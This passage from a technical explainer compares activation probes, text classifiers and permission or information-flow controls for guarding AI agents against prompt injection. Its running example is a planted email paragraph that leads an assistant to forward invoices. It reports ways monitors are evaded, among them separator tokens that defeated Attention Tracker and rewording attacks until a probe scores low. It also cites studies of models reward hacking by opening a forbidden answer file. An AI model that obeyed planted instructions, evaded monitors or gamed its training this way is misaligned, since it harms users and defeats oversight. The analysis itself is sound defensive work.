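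AUROC again understates the problem for an alarm. Duan's probes for harmful requests lost a median of only 0.024 AUROC, but their detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. An update can also shift every score by the same amount, which leaves AUROC unchanged but makes the old threshold unreliable.

For the most part, the information survived. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. He then found a cheaper repair that needs no new labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new versions, learns a map $A$ that turns the new vectors back into something close to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the result:

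$$\text{score}=\text{sigmoid}(w\cdot A h_{\text{new}}+b)$$

In the example, $A$ would be a quarter turn in the opposite direction, and the score would return to 0.94. In the repair test, 111 of the 216 cases needed fixing, and this method fixed all of them. A case counted as fixed if it recovered half the lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard, but the actual results were better. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and the repair returned them to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

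The study covers only two small models, and its labels describe the prompt, for example whether it contains personal details, which limits what it shows about tool calls. Those labels stay correct whichever model reads the prompt, but a label such as "the model obeyed the planted instruction" can become wrong after fine-tuning, which can make a model obey attacks it used to resist. Realignment would let the probe read the situation again, but someone would still have to run the new model and record what it does. Duan also found in 12 comparisons that probes reading the model's response lost more than probes reading the prompt (0.082 against 0.030), so checks that read the finished call may also lose more.

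When a developer switches to a different model, the new vectors may have a different length. Bakker and Louizos's angles solve that part of the problem, since a probe trained on angles to 300 anchors can be used on any model that has processed the same anchors. For the safety tests, they trained probes to predict whether a separate safety model would classify a response as unsafe. Moving a probe to a new model lowered its AUROC from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on the other. On one set of trivia questions, where the probe had to predict the correct answer, the average fell from 0.891 to 0.725.

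Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained directly on the new model worked well. The method can move a probe without labels from the new model, but checking whether the probe still works requires them. Anyone using the probe to refuse payments would therefore still need to test it on the new model, even if they don't have to train a new one.

A sensible rule is to retest the probe after any fine-tuning or change of model, and to do a smaller check after quantisation. New tool definitions or a rewritten system message also call for retesting because they alter the activations, and a threshold can fail just because users bring new kinds of task, as happened in Gao's AgentDojo test. If a provider updates its model every month, a customer who allows a 1% false-alarm rate would need at least 299 safe task runs for each update, or 3,588 a year, in addition to runs with attacks. Software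 can run most of these unattended, but they add computation beyond the probe's few multiplications per call. OpenAI says more broadly that evidence from one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next.

Until the retest is complete, the harness shouldn't use the old probe's scores. The pseudocode for the office manager's assistant therefore compares the model's version with the probe's and holds the call if they differ. A customer of a hosted service can do the same only if the provider announces updates in advance or lets customers stay on a fixed version.

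### Stored activations are somebody's data

Developers may want to save activations from real use for retesting. A vector recorded just after the assistant reads the supplier thread is derived from the office manager's emails, so it shouldn't be treated as anonymous. Duan's probes could tell from a single vector whether a text contained personal information, with a median AUROC of 0.848 before any update. The natural language autoencoders described earlier can produce a rough account of a passage from one vector. These results don't show that someone could recover her exact account number, but it would be rash to assume they couldn't. The safe policy is to give stored activations the same access rules and deletion date as the text they came from, and to delete them if she deletes the thread.

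The easiest way to protect the data is not to keep it. The server can compute the score, discard the vector, and log the score, the versions and the fingerprints, which is enough to show later what the harness decided and why. This also saves storage, since a full recording of a 2,000-token prompt in Qwen3-32B contains 666 million numbers and would take up about 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. Retesting and realignment don't need her emails, because a fixed set of invented test prompts can go through the old and new models.

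OpenAI is developing a service that applies the same idea to monitoring in general. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes automated checks on content that stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys the customer controls. When the checks detect a risk, OpenAI receives a limited signal that identifies the type of activity but doesn't include the prompts or responses. A probe's score could be sent in the same restricted form, but the article doesn't say whether OpenAI's checks read activations, and the signal goes to OpenAI rather than to a harness about to run a tool call.

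Under a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI discards a customer's prompts and responses once it has processed a request. Diario TI notes that this can leave the company's monitors with less context. It also means the customer has to investigate flagged calls. If a hosted probe flags the call to forward the invoices and the provider has kept nothing, someone at the office manager's firm has to open the supplier thread and find the outsider's paragraph.

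## Does reading activations beat a classifier that reads the text?

An external classifier avoids most of these access problems, because anyone who has the agent's text can run one. A probe needs some other advantage to justify the extra access. In the published comparisons, probes are mostly about as accurate as language models that read the text, and they use far less compute. Using both gives the best results.

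*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, found that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers at overseeing language models. The two methods made uncorrelated errors, which suggested combining them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic data to recognise conversations that might lead to serious harm. On real data unlike the training data, the probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91. Medium-sized language models did about as well but needed roughly a million times as much computation. McKenzie and colleagues proposed using probes as the first filter in a cascade, and Google and Anthropic have since built systems of this kind.

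Both companies' published tests cover people seeking a chatbot's help with cyberattacks or weapons. They don't cover an agent about to make a bad tool call or memory write, so the results apply to those cases only indirectly.

### Accuracy on prompts to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt to predict whether the user wants help with a cyberattack. The paper compares these probes with three Gemini models that were given the text of the same prompt and told to classify it.

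The simplest probe averages a linear score over every token. The probe selected for further tests passes each token's vector through a small neural network, computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. Both probes read a single layer in the middle of the model.

| Error rate | Simple probe | Selected probe | Flash-Lite | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
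| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 55.4% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Missed attacks that build up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 27.4% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
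| Missed attacks disguised with known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 10.6% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 41.8% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 6.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The selected probe did slightly worse overall than Flash and Pro, but better than Flash-Lite. The paper's text claims that one version of the probe outperformed all the language models, but its main table gives that version an error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's 2.04% and Pro's 2.21%. Given the wide uncertainty, it is fair to call the probe about as accurate as the language models.

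The comparison depends heavily on which errors matter most. In the weighted figure, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This makes sense for a company screening everyone's prompts, since nearly all of them are harmless. Someone protecting payments might care more about missed attacks. On attacks that build up over several turns, the probe missed about twice as many as Flash. That result is especially relevant to agents, because their tasks can run to hundreds of steps.

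The choice of probe also mattered more than the choice between a good probe and a good language model. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. Changing the design lowered the error about 13 times as much as this selection typically did. They also used an automated system, AlphaEvolve, to generate and test about 2,500 designs. The best had an error of 2.53%, about the same as the probes they had designed themselves.

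The text classifiers in the Google comparison are all language models, but much simpler ones can be good enough. Sinha's classifier based on word counts did about as well as his logistic probe. However, Gao found that reading activations improved on text features in two of his four settings.

### What goes wrong on long inputs

The simple probe missed 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts because its average dilutes them. The test prompts contained more than 900,000 tokens on average, most of them harmless computer code. Suppose the attack takes up 50 tokens with a score of 5 each, before the sigmoid, and every other token scores −2. The average is

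$$\frac{50\times 5+899{,}950\times(-2)}{900{,}000}\approx -1.9996$$

which is almost the same as for a prompt with no attack.

Taking the maximum instead keeps the score at 5, but false alarms become a serious problem at this length. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens vary independently, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens sets off the alarm 59% of the time. One of the paper's maximum-based probes caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe's ten-token average is a compromise that makes it harder for a single odd token to set off the alarm.

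Training on long prompts also works. A probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and falsely flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but training took 22 times the resources because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The selected probe nearly matched these error rates after training only on short prompts.

The office manager's assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale when it reads a long supplier thread with one bad paragraph. A probe that reads activations only at the last token of the prompt avoids the averaging, but it depends on the model having carried the relevant information forward to that token.

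### How Anthropic trained its probe

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe Anthropic built to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads every layer of the model at every token, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

The training labels mark only whether a whole exchange was harmful, but the probe has to score each token. An agent's designer would have the same problem. Suppose two runs both begin with the assistant opening the supplier thread, but one ends with the invoices going to the outsider and the other with a summary. Ordinary training would label the shared opening unsafe in the first run and safe in the second, pushing its score towards 0.5 even though nothing bad has happened yet.

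Anthropic's solution is to average the probe's totals over the last 16 tokens and then give more weight in training to the tokens where that average is high. If $\bar z_t$ is the average at token $t$, the weight is

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are, and Anthropic set it to 1. For two tokens with averages of 3 and −2, the weights are 99.3% and 0.7%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, any token with a high score gets nearly all the weight, so training penalises the false alarm heavily. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and it did best with both.

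This method may need a shorter averaging window for tool calls, because a false account number takes only a few tokens, while a harmful answer about weapons may go on for hundreds.

Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information out of a model. The company set each monitor's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than a small text classifier and almost as well as one about three times larger, which Anthropic had made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, and Google hasn't tested its designs with all layers.

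The probe's training labels were scores from a text classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned, although labels from Anthropic's usual synthetic data worked about as well. So the probe approximated, using little compute, judgements that another model could make from the text, as we would expect from the argument about the information ceiling.

### Do they make different mistakes?

Two monitors with the same accuracy are worth combining only if they fail on different cases. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the larger text classifier ranked attack attempts less similarly than the two text classifiers did, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger text classifier let fewer attacks succeed than using either alone, and it beat averaging the scores of the two text classifiers.

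This is good evidence that adding a probe to a text monitor can help in practice. It doesn't contradict the theoretical point that activations contain no information beyond the model's input, because two methods can use the same information and still make different mistakes. The gain may be slightly inflated, since the researchers chose the averaging weights on the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well. Part of the gain may also have come from the probe's use of a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. A text classifier built from Sonnet might have made different mistakes too.

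Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) makes a similar claim about reward hacking. It reports that the company's probes catch cases that language models miss when they read the chain of thought. Goodfire averaged a model's activations on simple invented coding examples with and without cheating, and used the difference between the averages as the probe's direction. To check what this direction represented, the company searched internet text for the passages that scored highest. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on a speed test instead of in normal use.

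Goodfire sells monitors based on probes, so this is a vendor's claim about its own product. It also leaves out any cases that the text monitors caught and the probes missed. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the benchmark and which of three open models it tested. Prompt injection attacks on an assistant are far rarer, so a high share of correct alarms in Goodfire's setting wouldn't carry over. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking also include recognising that a task is an evaluation, which is very different from cheating on it. Wilhelm and Kao showed that a model can have a very high activation score for reward hacking and almost never exploit its environment.

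Goodfire has since used probes in training as well. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the company gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. With ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time, so Goodfire used a probe to penalise cheating. It has tested this only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. If the method works at scale, it could reduce the need for monitoring. However, a model trained against a probe may learn to evade it, so a separate text monitor would still be useful.

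### What a cascade costs

In a cascade, a cheap monitor checks everything, and a more expensive one checks only what the first flags. If the cheap monitor costs $c_1$ per case, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of cases goes on to the expensive one, the average cost is

$$C=c_1+e\,c_2$$

Anthropic has built a cascade with a text classifier at the first stage and another with a probe there, which makes them easy to compare. Let the cost of the second-stage text classifier be 1. In the earlier system, the first stage was a text classifier about a third as expensive, and it passed on about 10% of traffic, so

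$$C=\tfrac{1}{3}+0.10\times 1=0.43$$

More than three quarters of that is the cost of the first stage. The newer system has a probe at the first stage, and it passes on 5.5% of traffic. By the paper's estimate, a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a 4-billion-parameter text classifier needs about 8 billion. We can therefore treat the probe's cost as zero:

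$$C=0+0.055\times 1=0.055$$

This is about an eighth of the earlier cost, which agrees with the saving that Anthropic reports.

| Anthropic's system | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for input and output | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One text classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
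| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Costs are relative to the system in the first row. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

The probe clearly saves a lot of computation, but the evidence that it improves robustness is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues describe the system with the probe as the most robust because it had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses. But testers found one such weakness in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found about 1.7 at the rate for the two text classifiers, so the difference could easily be luck. The system with the probe also refused slightly more traffic than the system with two text classifiers. It is reasonable to conclude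 that the probe greatly reduced the computation the cascade needed without making it noticeably less safe.

These figures do come from people who were trying to defeat the monitors. Attackers can adapt to either kind of monitor, for example by rewording an email until a probe scores it low or by planting instructions for the model that reviews the text. Most published figures come from tests that don't include such adaptation.

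Google's cascade is slightly different in that it has two thresholds and sends only the prompts that score between them to the language model. The probe decides the rest, including those that score very high. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues say that such a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same to check, sending 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the larger saving must come from sending fewer prompts or mostly shorter ones. The error bars of most of these systems overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

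### Attacks that the first stage misses

In a cascade, the text monitor checks only the calls that the probe flags, so it can't catch an unsafe call that the probe misses. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 unsafe calls over a year. If the probe flags 900 of them and the text monitor recognises 95% of those, the cascade catches 855. A perfect text monitor would raise that to only 900.

The designer can lower the probe's threshold for review. At a threshold of 0.5, four of the ten invented cases from the office manager's assistant go to the text monitor, but the call that sends her contacts to an address planted in a calendar invitation scores 0.38 and goes through without review. At 0.3, six cases go to the text monitor, including all four unsafe ones. The two extra reviews take little compute, and neither has to interrupt her. By the calculation above, Anthropic's probe could send 43% of all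 traffic to the next stage before its cascade used as much compute as the one with two text classifiers.

Anthropic's final score for a reviewed exchange combines the totals of both monitors:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{text}}$$

The call that sends the invoices to the accountant had a probe score of 0.72, which corresponds to a total of 0.94. Suppose the text monitor sees that the office manager asked for this and gives it a total of −3. Then

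$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\times 0.94+0.45\times(-3)=-0.83$$

for a score of 0.30, and the call can run without her approval. The calendar case has a probe total of −0.49. If the text monitor gives it 2, the combined total is 0.63, for a score of 0.65, and the harness holds the call. But this works only if the threshold for review is low enough for the text monitor to see it.

Whether different mistakes help therefore depends on how the designer connects the monitors. Suppose each one catches 90% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that their mistakes are independent:

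| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm if either monitor flags the call | 99% | 1.99% |
| Raise the alarm only if both flag it | 81% | 0.01% |

If both monitors missed exactly the same attacks, either rule would catch 90%. A strict cascade works like the second rule, so independent mistakes reduce false alarms but make the system miss more attacks. To catch more attacks than one monitor alone, the system must also send the text monitor calls that the probe isn't confident about. Running both monitors every time may be worthwhile for a few dangerous actions, such as payments.

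A random sample of the calls the probe doesn't flag is useful mainly for measuring how many unsafe calls the probe misses. With OpenAI's 5% sample, the text monitor would see only about 5 of the 100 unsafe calls that the probe let through. Adding that sample to Anthropic's cascade would nearly double the cost, from 0.055 to 0.102. Without a sample like this, though, Anthropic couldn't tell from live traffic how many attacks the probe was missing.

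### How long the agent has to wait

A probe's score is ready almost as soon as the model finishes the call. A text monitor has to do its own computation, although it can start before the call is finished. Anthropic's text classifiers process the answer in batches while the model is still writing it. They also reuse cached computation from the earlier text, which is useful for agents because their prompts keep growing.

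If a text monitor still needs two seconds per call, checking every call would add nearly seven minutes for a coding agent that makes 200 calls in one turn. If a probe passed only 5.5% of the calls to the monitor, the agent would wait for 11 checks, or 22 seconds. The share might be quite different for an agent, since the 5.5% comes from traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Reviewing the text later avoids the wait, but it is too late to stop an email from being sent. This is true even of frequent reviews, such as those OpenAI plans to run on its internal coding traffic at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit.

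### Reasons, and use with any model

When the probe gives the invoices a score of 0.94, the office manager learns only that something looks wrong. A language model that reads the text can explain what it found:

> The user asked for a summary. The recipient's address appears only in a message from outside the firm, in a paragraph directed at AI assistants.

She can check the explanation against the thread in a minute. It could be wrong, and the agent's reasoning can lead a text monitor to treat a bad action as justified, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's Mythos 5. But a specific claim about an email is much easier to check than a score. Not every text monitor gives an explanation, since fine-tuned classifiers like Anthropic's also return a score.

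A text monitor can also look for more evidence. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's investigating agent can read the whole history of the agent under review and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. In the invoice example, a similar check could look up whether anyone at the firm had ever written to that address. The assistant's activations wouldn't show this unless the information was already in its prompt or training data.

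The designer can change what a language model flags by editing its instructions. If the firm decides that its customer list is confidential, one new sentence may be enough, while a probe would need new labelled examples. Flash also handled the rewritten attacks better than the probe did, perhaps because it could draw on general knowledge instead of a fixed set of training cases.

Text monitors are also easier to move between models. Anthropic used classifiers based on Claude Haiku 4.5 to guard both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the probe that guards Sonnet 4.5 has to read that model's own activations. If the office manager's firm switched its assistant to another company's model, it could keep its text monitor but should retest it, because the new model may write differently or reveal less in its reasoning.

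## What can permissions and other application controls do that a probe cannot?

Probes and text monitors estimate how likely a call is to be harmful, while a permission rule allows or refuses a call without making that estimate. If the office manager's firm lets its assistant email only the firm's staff and accountant, the harness refuses every call that would send the invoices to the outsider, however persuasive his paragraph is and whatever the model computes while reading it.

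Application controls matter most when an attacker can keep trying, because a rule that forbids an action blocks it on every attempt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which attackers adapted their prompt injections to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. A probe can't guarantee that it will catch every attempt, and attackers have already beaten at least one monitor of internal state. Attention Tracker had a perfect AUROC on standard benchmarks, but it missed 69% of the attacks in another set, and an attack that only added separator tokens made it miss all of them.

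Fixed rules guarantee protection only against the actions they forbid. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), two small Qwen models each faced 156 attacks while a monitor enforced fixed rules. Two attacks succeeded against one model and 12 against the other, all in a task where the attacker wanted false information and no rule prohibited the action. The rules determine which attacks can succeed, and the choice of model affects only how often those attacks succeed.

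### Permissions for the task at hand

Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its current task needs. Progent enforces this by checking the tool and arguments of every call against a set of rules. In its developers' tests, it cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They also tried an attack designed to persuade the language model that writes Progent's rules, which succeeded in 2.6% of attempts. The researchers, who work for a security vendor, warn that the way they disguised this attack may also have made the agent less likely to obey it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

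Progent doesn't track where an argument came from. If the assistant is allowed to pay suppliers, a rule about the payment tool applies the same way whether the office manager typed the account number or it came from the outsider's paragraph.

### CaMeL keeps untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does track this. It uses two language models, and as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) explains, the privileged model processes only trusted instructions while the quarantined model handles untrusted data. The office manager's request for a summary would go like this:

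1. The privileged model reads her request, but not the thread, and writes a short program that opens the thread, gets a summary and shows it to her.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. The quarantined model reads the thread and writes the summary. It has no tools, so the outsider's paragraph can spoil the summary but can't send an email.
4. The interpreter attaches a capability to each value, which records where the value came from and who may read it.
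5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the capabilities of the arguments against the policy.

The final check is needed when a call includes data from the thread. Suppose she asks the assistant to send the invoices to the address in the supplier's latest message. She chose to send an email, but the outsider may have supplied the address, so the interpreter can block the call or prompt her to confirm it.

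According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it is designed to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Task completion can fall much further in a single application. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and Gordon, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of banking tasks it completes. CaMeL can also leak information indirectly, for example when private data determines whether the program stops with an error.

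### FIDES labels the data

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), lets the model plan as it goes instead of writing the whole program in advance. Every piece of data has a label that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the software combines their labels:

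$$(t_1,R_1)\sqcup(t_2,R_2)=(t_1\wedge t_2,\;R_1\cap R_2)$$

Here $t$ is true if the data is trusted, and $R$ is the set of permitted readers. The result is trusted only if both pieces of data are, and only people who may read both may read the result. Suppose the office manager, the director and the accountant may read the invoices, and the office manager, the director and the supplier may read the thread. Only the office manager and the director can then read a text based on both.

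Before a call runs, the software can require that a consequential action depend only on trusted data and that a message go only to permitted readers. The call to forward the invoices to the outsider violates both requirements.

With these checks alone, the assistant would be nearly useless. Once the thread enters the prompt, everything the model writes counts as untrusted, so the assistant couldn't send the invoices to the accountant even if the office manager asked. FIDES therefore stores the thread in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can have a separate model summarise the contents, then pass the summary to a tool without reading it. It can also get a yes-or-no answer to a question such as whether the supplier wants a meeting. A policy may accept that answer because a single bit can't carry an instruction, though the outsider could still make the answer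 wrong.

On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. With policy checks on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed when there was no attack, and the last column is the simple average.

| GPT-4o agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
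| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The ordinary agent lost 42 points under the checks, and FIDES recovered about 8 of them. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent rose to 16%. The security result is somewhat optimistic because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. A firm would have to label its data without knowing where an attack will arrive.

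### Rules with proofs

The software that enforces a policy can itself have bugs. LeanGuard and Agenra reduce this risk by making the policy decision in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, proved that their software allows a call only when the written policy permits it. The rules can refer to earlier events, such as whether a customer confirmed this exact exchange. In simulated customer service with five Qwen models, agents without the guard made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, and agents with it made none. Task success was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% with it when the harness told the model which rule it had broken, a difference within the noise.

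LeanGuard disrupted legitimate work much more on a second benchmark, where the agents had permission only to read data. It cut the success rate of direct injections from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect injections from 22.3% to 3.8%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom application, where ordinary tasks rarely change anything, that share stayed at 75%.

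Agenra, by Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), also limits how often the agent can use each permission. In its main example, an agent may email the public part of a report to Alice once. The text must come from a tool that removes the private fields, and the address must come from a designated directory. A failed attempt still uses up the permission.

Limits like this make policies tricky to edit. Suppose one permission lets the agent delete file B once, and the next lets it delete file A once. If someone extends the first permission to cover both files, deleting A uses it up. A legitimate task that deletes A and then B now fails, and the agent can delete A twice, which the original policy prevented. Among 51 test revisions, Agenra certified all 21 that kept every legitimate task working and none of the 30 that broke one. Its certificate doesn't show that a change is safe, however. Raising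 the email limit to two breaks no task but lets the agent send a second email.

### Changes between approval and execution

Suppose the office manager approves a payment to a supplier, but the director suspends all payments to that supplier before this one runs. The approval is no longer valid. A probe can't detect this, because the model computed its activations before the director acted. The harness has to check the approval again just before it runs the call.

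Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, does this by issuing a sealed record at the moment of approval:

$$\tau=\text{MAC}_k(a\,\|\,\pi(z)\,\|\,n)$$

The record covers the exact action $a$, the facts $\pi(z)$ that justified the approval (such as who gave it and under which policy) and a single-use number $n$. MAC is a cryptographic code that only the holder of the key $k$ can produce. Just before the call runs, the harness looks up the current facts, compares them with the record and confirms that nobody has used $n$ before.

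Shu tested the system on 10,302 proposed calls from AgentDojo. Changes after approval had made 4,403 of them invalid.

| What the harness checks before running the call | Invalid calls that ran |
|---|---|
| Nothing further after the approval | 100% |
| Only that the action is the same | 60.5% |
| Only that the surrounding facts still hold | 39.0% |
| Both | 0% |

All 5,899 valid calls ran in every case. But the changes were synthetic and matched the facts Shu's record covers. On a broader set of 2,560 attacks from other researchers, 25% of the invalid actions still ran, mostly because they depended on facts missing from the record. The mechanism also doesn't replace a defence against prompt injection, since attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in 1.6% of runs with or without it.

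### What the rules depend on

A proof that software follows its policy doesn't show that the policy is right. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft their rules from written company policies, then corrected the rules by hand. They note that the proofs wouldn't catch a mistake made while writing the rules.

The harness also relies on accurate tool descriptions. In one of Agenra's tests, the description of a batch tool listed fewer effects than the tool had, and the monitor let the tool delete something the policy didn't cover. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the position of the check also determines which operations are visible to the rules and which effects they can block. A rule applied only to the call to run a script may not cover the files the script then opens.

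Source labels are probably the weakest of these foundations. CaMeL and FIDES treat what the user types as trusted, so if the office manager copies the outsider's paragraph into her request, that paragraph becomes a trusted instruction. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed version of FIDES also trusts data that someone forgot to label.

### What correct rules still miss, and whether a probe would catch it

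Application controls can miss a permitted tool being used for the wrong purpose. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests a guard that checks a customer service agent's calls against fixed rules, without access to the conversation. The guard can receive identical calls for a refund the company has approved and a refund to a customer who wants to keep the item. The prompt-injection probes described so far are designed to detect planted instructions. This attack needs none, so the probes' results don't show that they would catch it.

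**Permitted calls can be harmful together.** Suppose the assistant may add contacts and may send invoices to contacts. The outsider could get it to add him as a contact and then send him the invoices. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, show that a rule that checks one call at a time can't distinguish some harmful sequences from harmless ones. Their system checks whether each new subgoal stays within the task the user approved. It blocked all 48 harmful cases and completed all 48 matching harmless ones, but someone must first specify the task in a formal vocabulary. The evidence for probes is discouraging, since the probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* did barely better than chance at predicting whether a run would ever leak a secret.

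Permission rules can miss an argument that is well-formed but wrong. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) shows that a rule about destinations can allow a message containing a secret to go to an approved recipient. Checking the contents as well blocks some legitimate messages. Yeats and colleagues showed that probes can detect wrong argument values, but those were mistakes the model made without an attack. Sinha studied attacks but labelled only the choice of tool, so his results don't show whether probes can detect wrong arguments caused by an attack.

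Some tasks are too open-ended to specify in advance. The office manager might tell her assistant to deal with whatever the supplier is asking for. Nobody can list the permitted actions beforehand, because they depend on an email from outside. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that separating instructions from data can't fully solve this, because any data a model acts on has to influence what it does. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks most of them by design. An exposure probe would also do poorly, since harmless notes that look like instructions often trigger it.

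Rules on tool calls don't cover the agent's final reply. With LeanGuard, attackers still succeeded in 30.2% of customer service and travel runs where the harm was in the response, compared with 41.0% without it. The leak probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* checks for a disclosed secret rather than a false statement.

### The email example under five controls

The table shows what we would expect from a well-made version of each control.

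| What goes wrong | Least privilege | Flow rules | Human approval | Text classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a summary, the assistant forwards the invoices to the outsider | Stops it, since a summary needs no email | Stop it | Stops it if she checks the address | Probably catches it | Probably catches it |
| Asked to pay the supplier, it uses the outsider's account number | Misses it, since the task needs a payment | Stop it | Stops it if she checks the number | May catch it | Untested in an attack |
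| Asked to send the accountant the invoices, it attaches the payroll by mistake | Stops it only if the task excludes the payroll | Miss it if the accountant may read the payroll | Stops it if she opens the file | May catch it | May catch it, as a wrong argument |
| The summary repeats a false claim about the supplier's bank | No call to check | No call to check | She is the person misled | May flag the claim | Untested |
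| The director suspends payments after she approves one | Stops it only if the harness checks again | Miss it | Misses it, since she has already approved | Misses it | Misses it |

Human approval could stop several of these failures, but only if the office manager reads every request carefully. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends a fixed limit on approval requests and suggests asking people only about what rules can't decide, such as whether a report is true. The paper simulated the approvals, so it doesn't show how well real people would review requests.

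### A probe may refuse a call but never permit one

A designer who uses both a policy and a probe has to decide what happens when they disagree. A sensible rule is that the probe may hold or refuse a call that the policy permits, but may never release one that the policy forbids. In symbols, with score $s$ and threshold $\theta$, a call runs without review only if

$$\text{policy permits the call}\;\;\text{and}\;\; s<\theta$$

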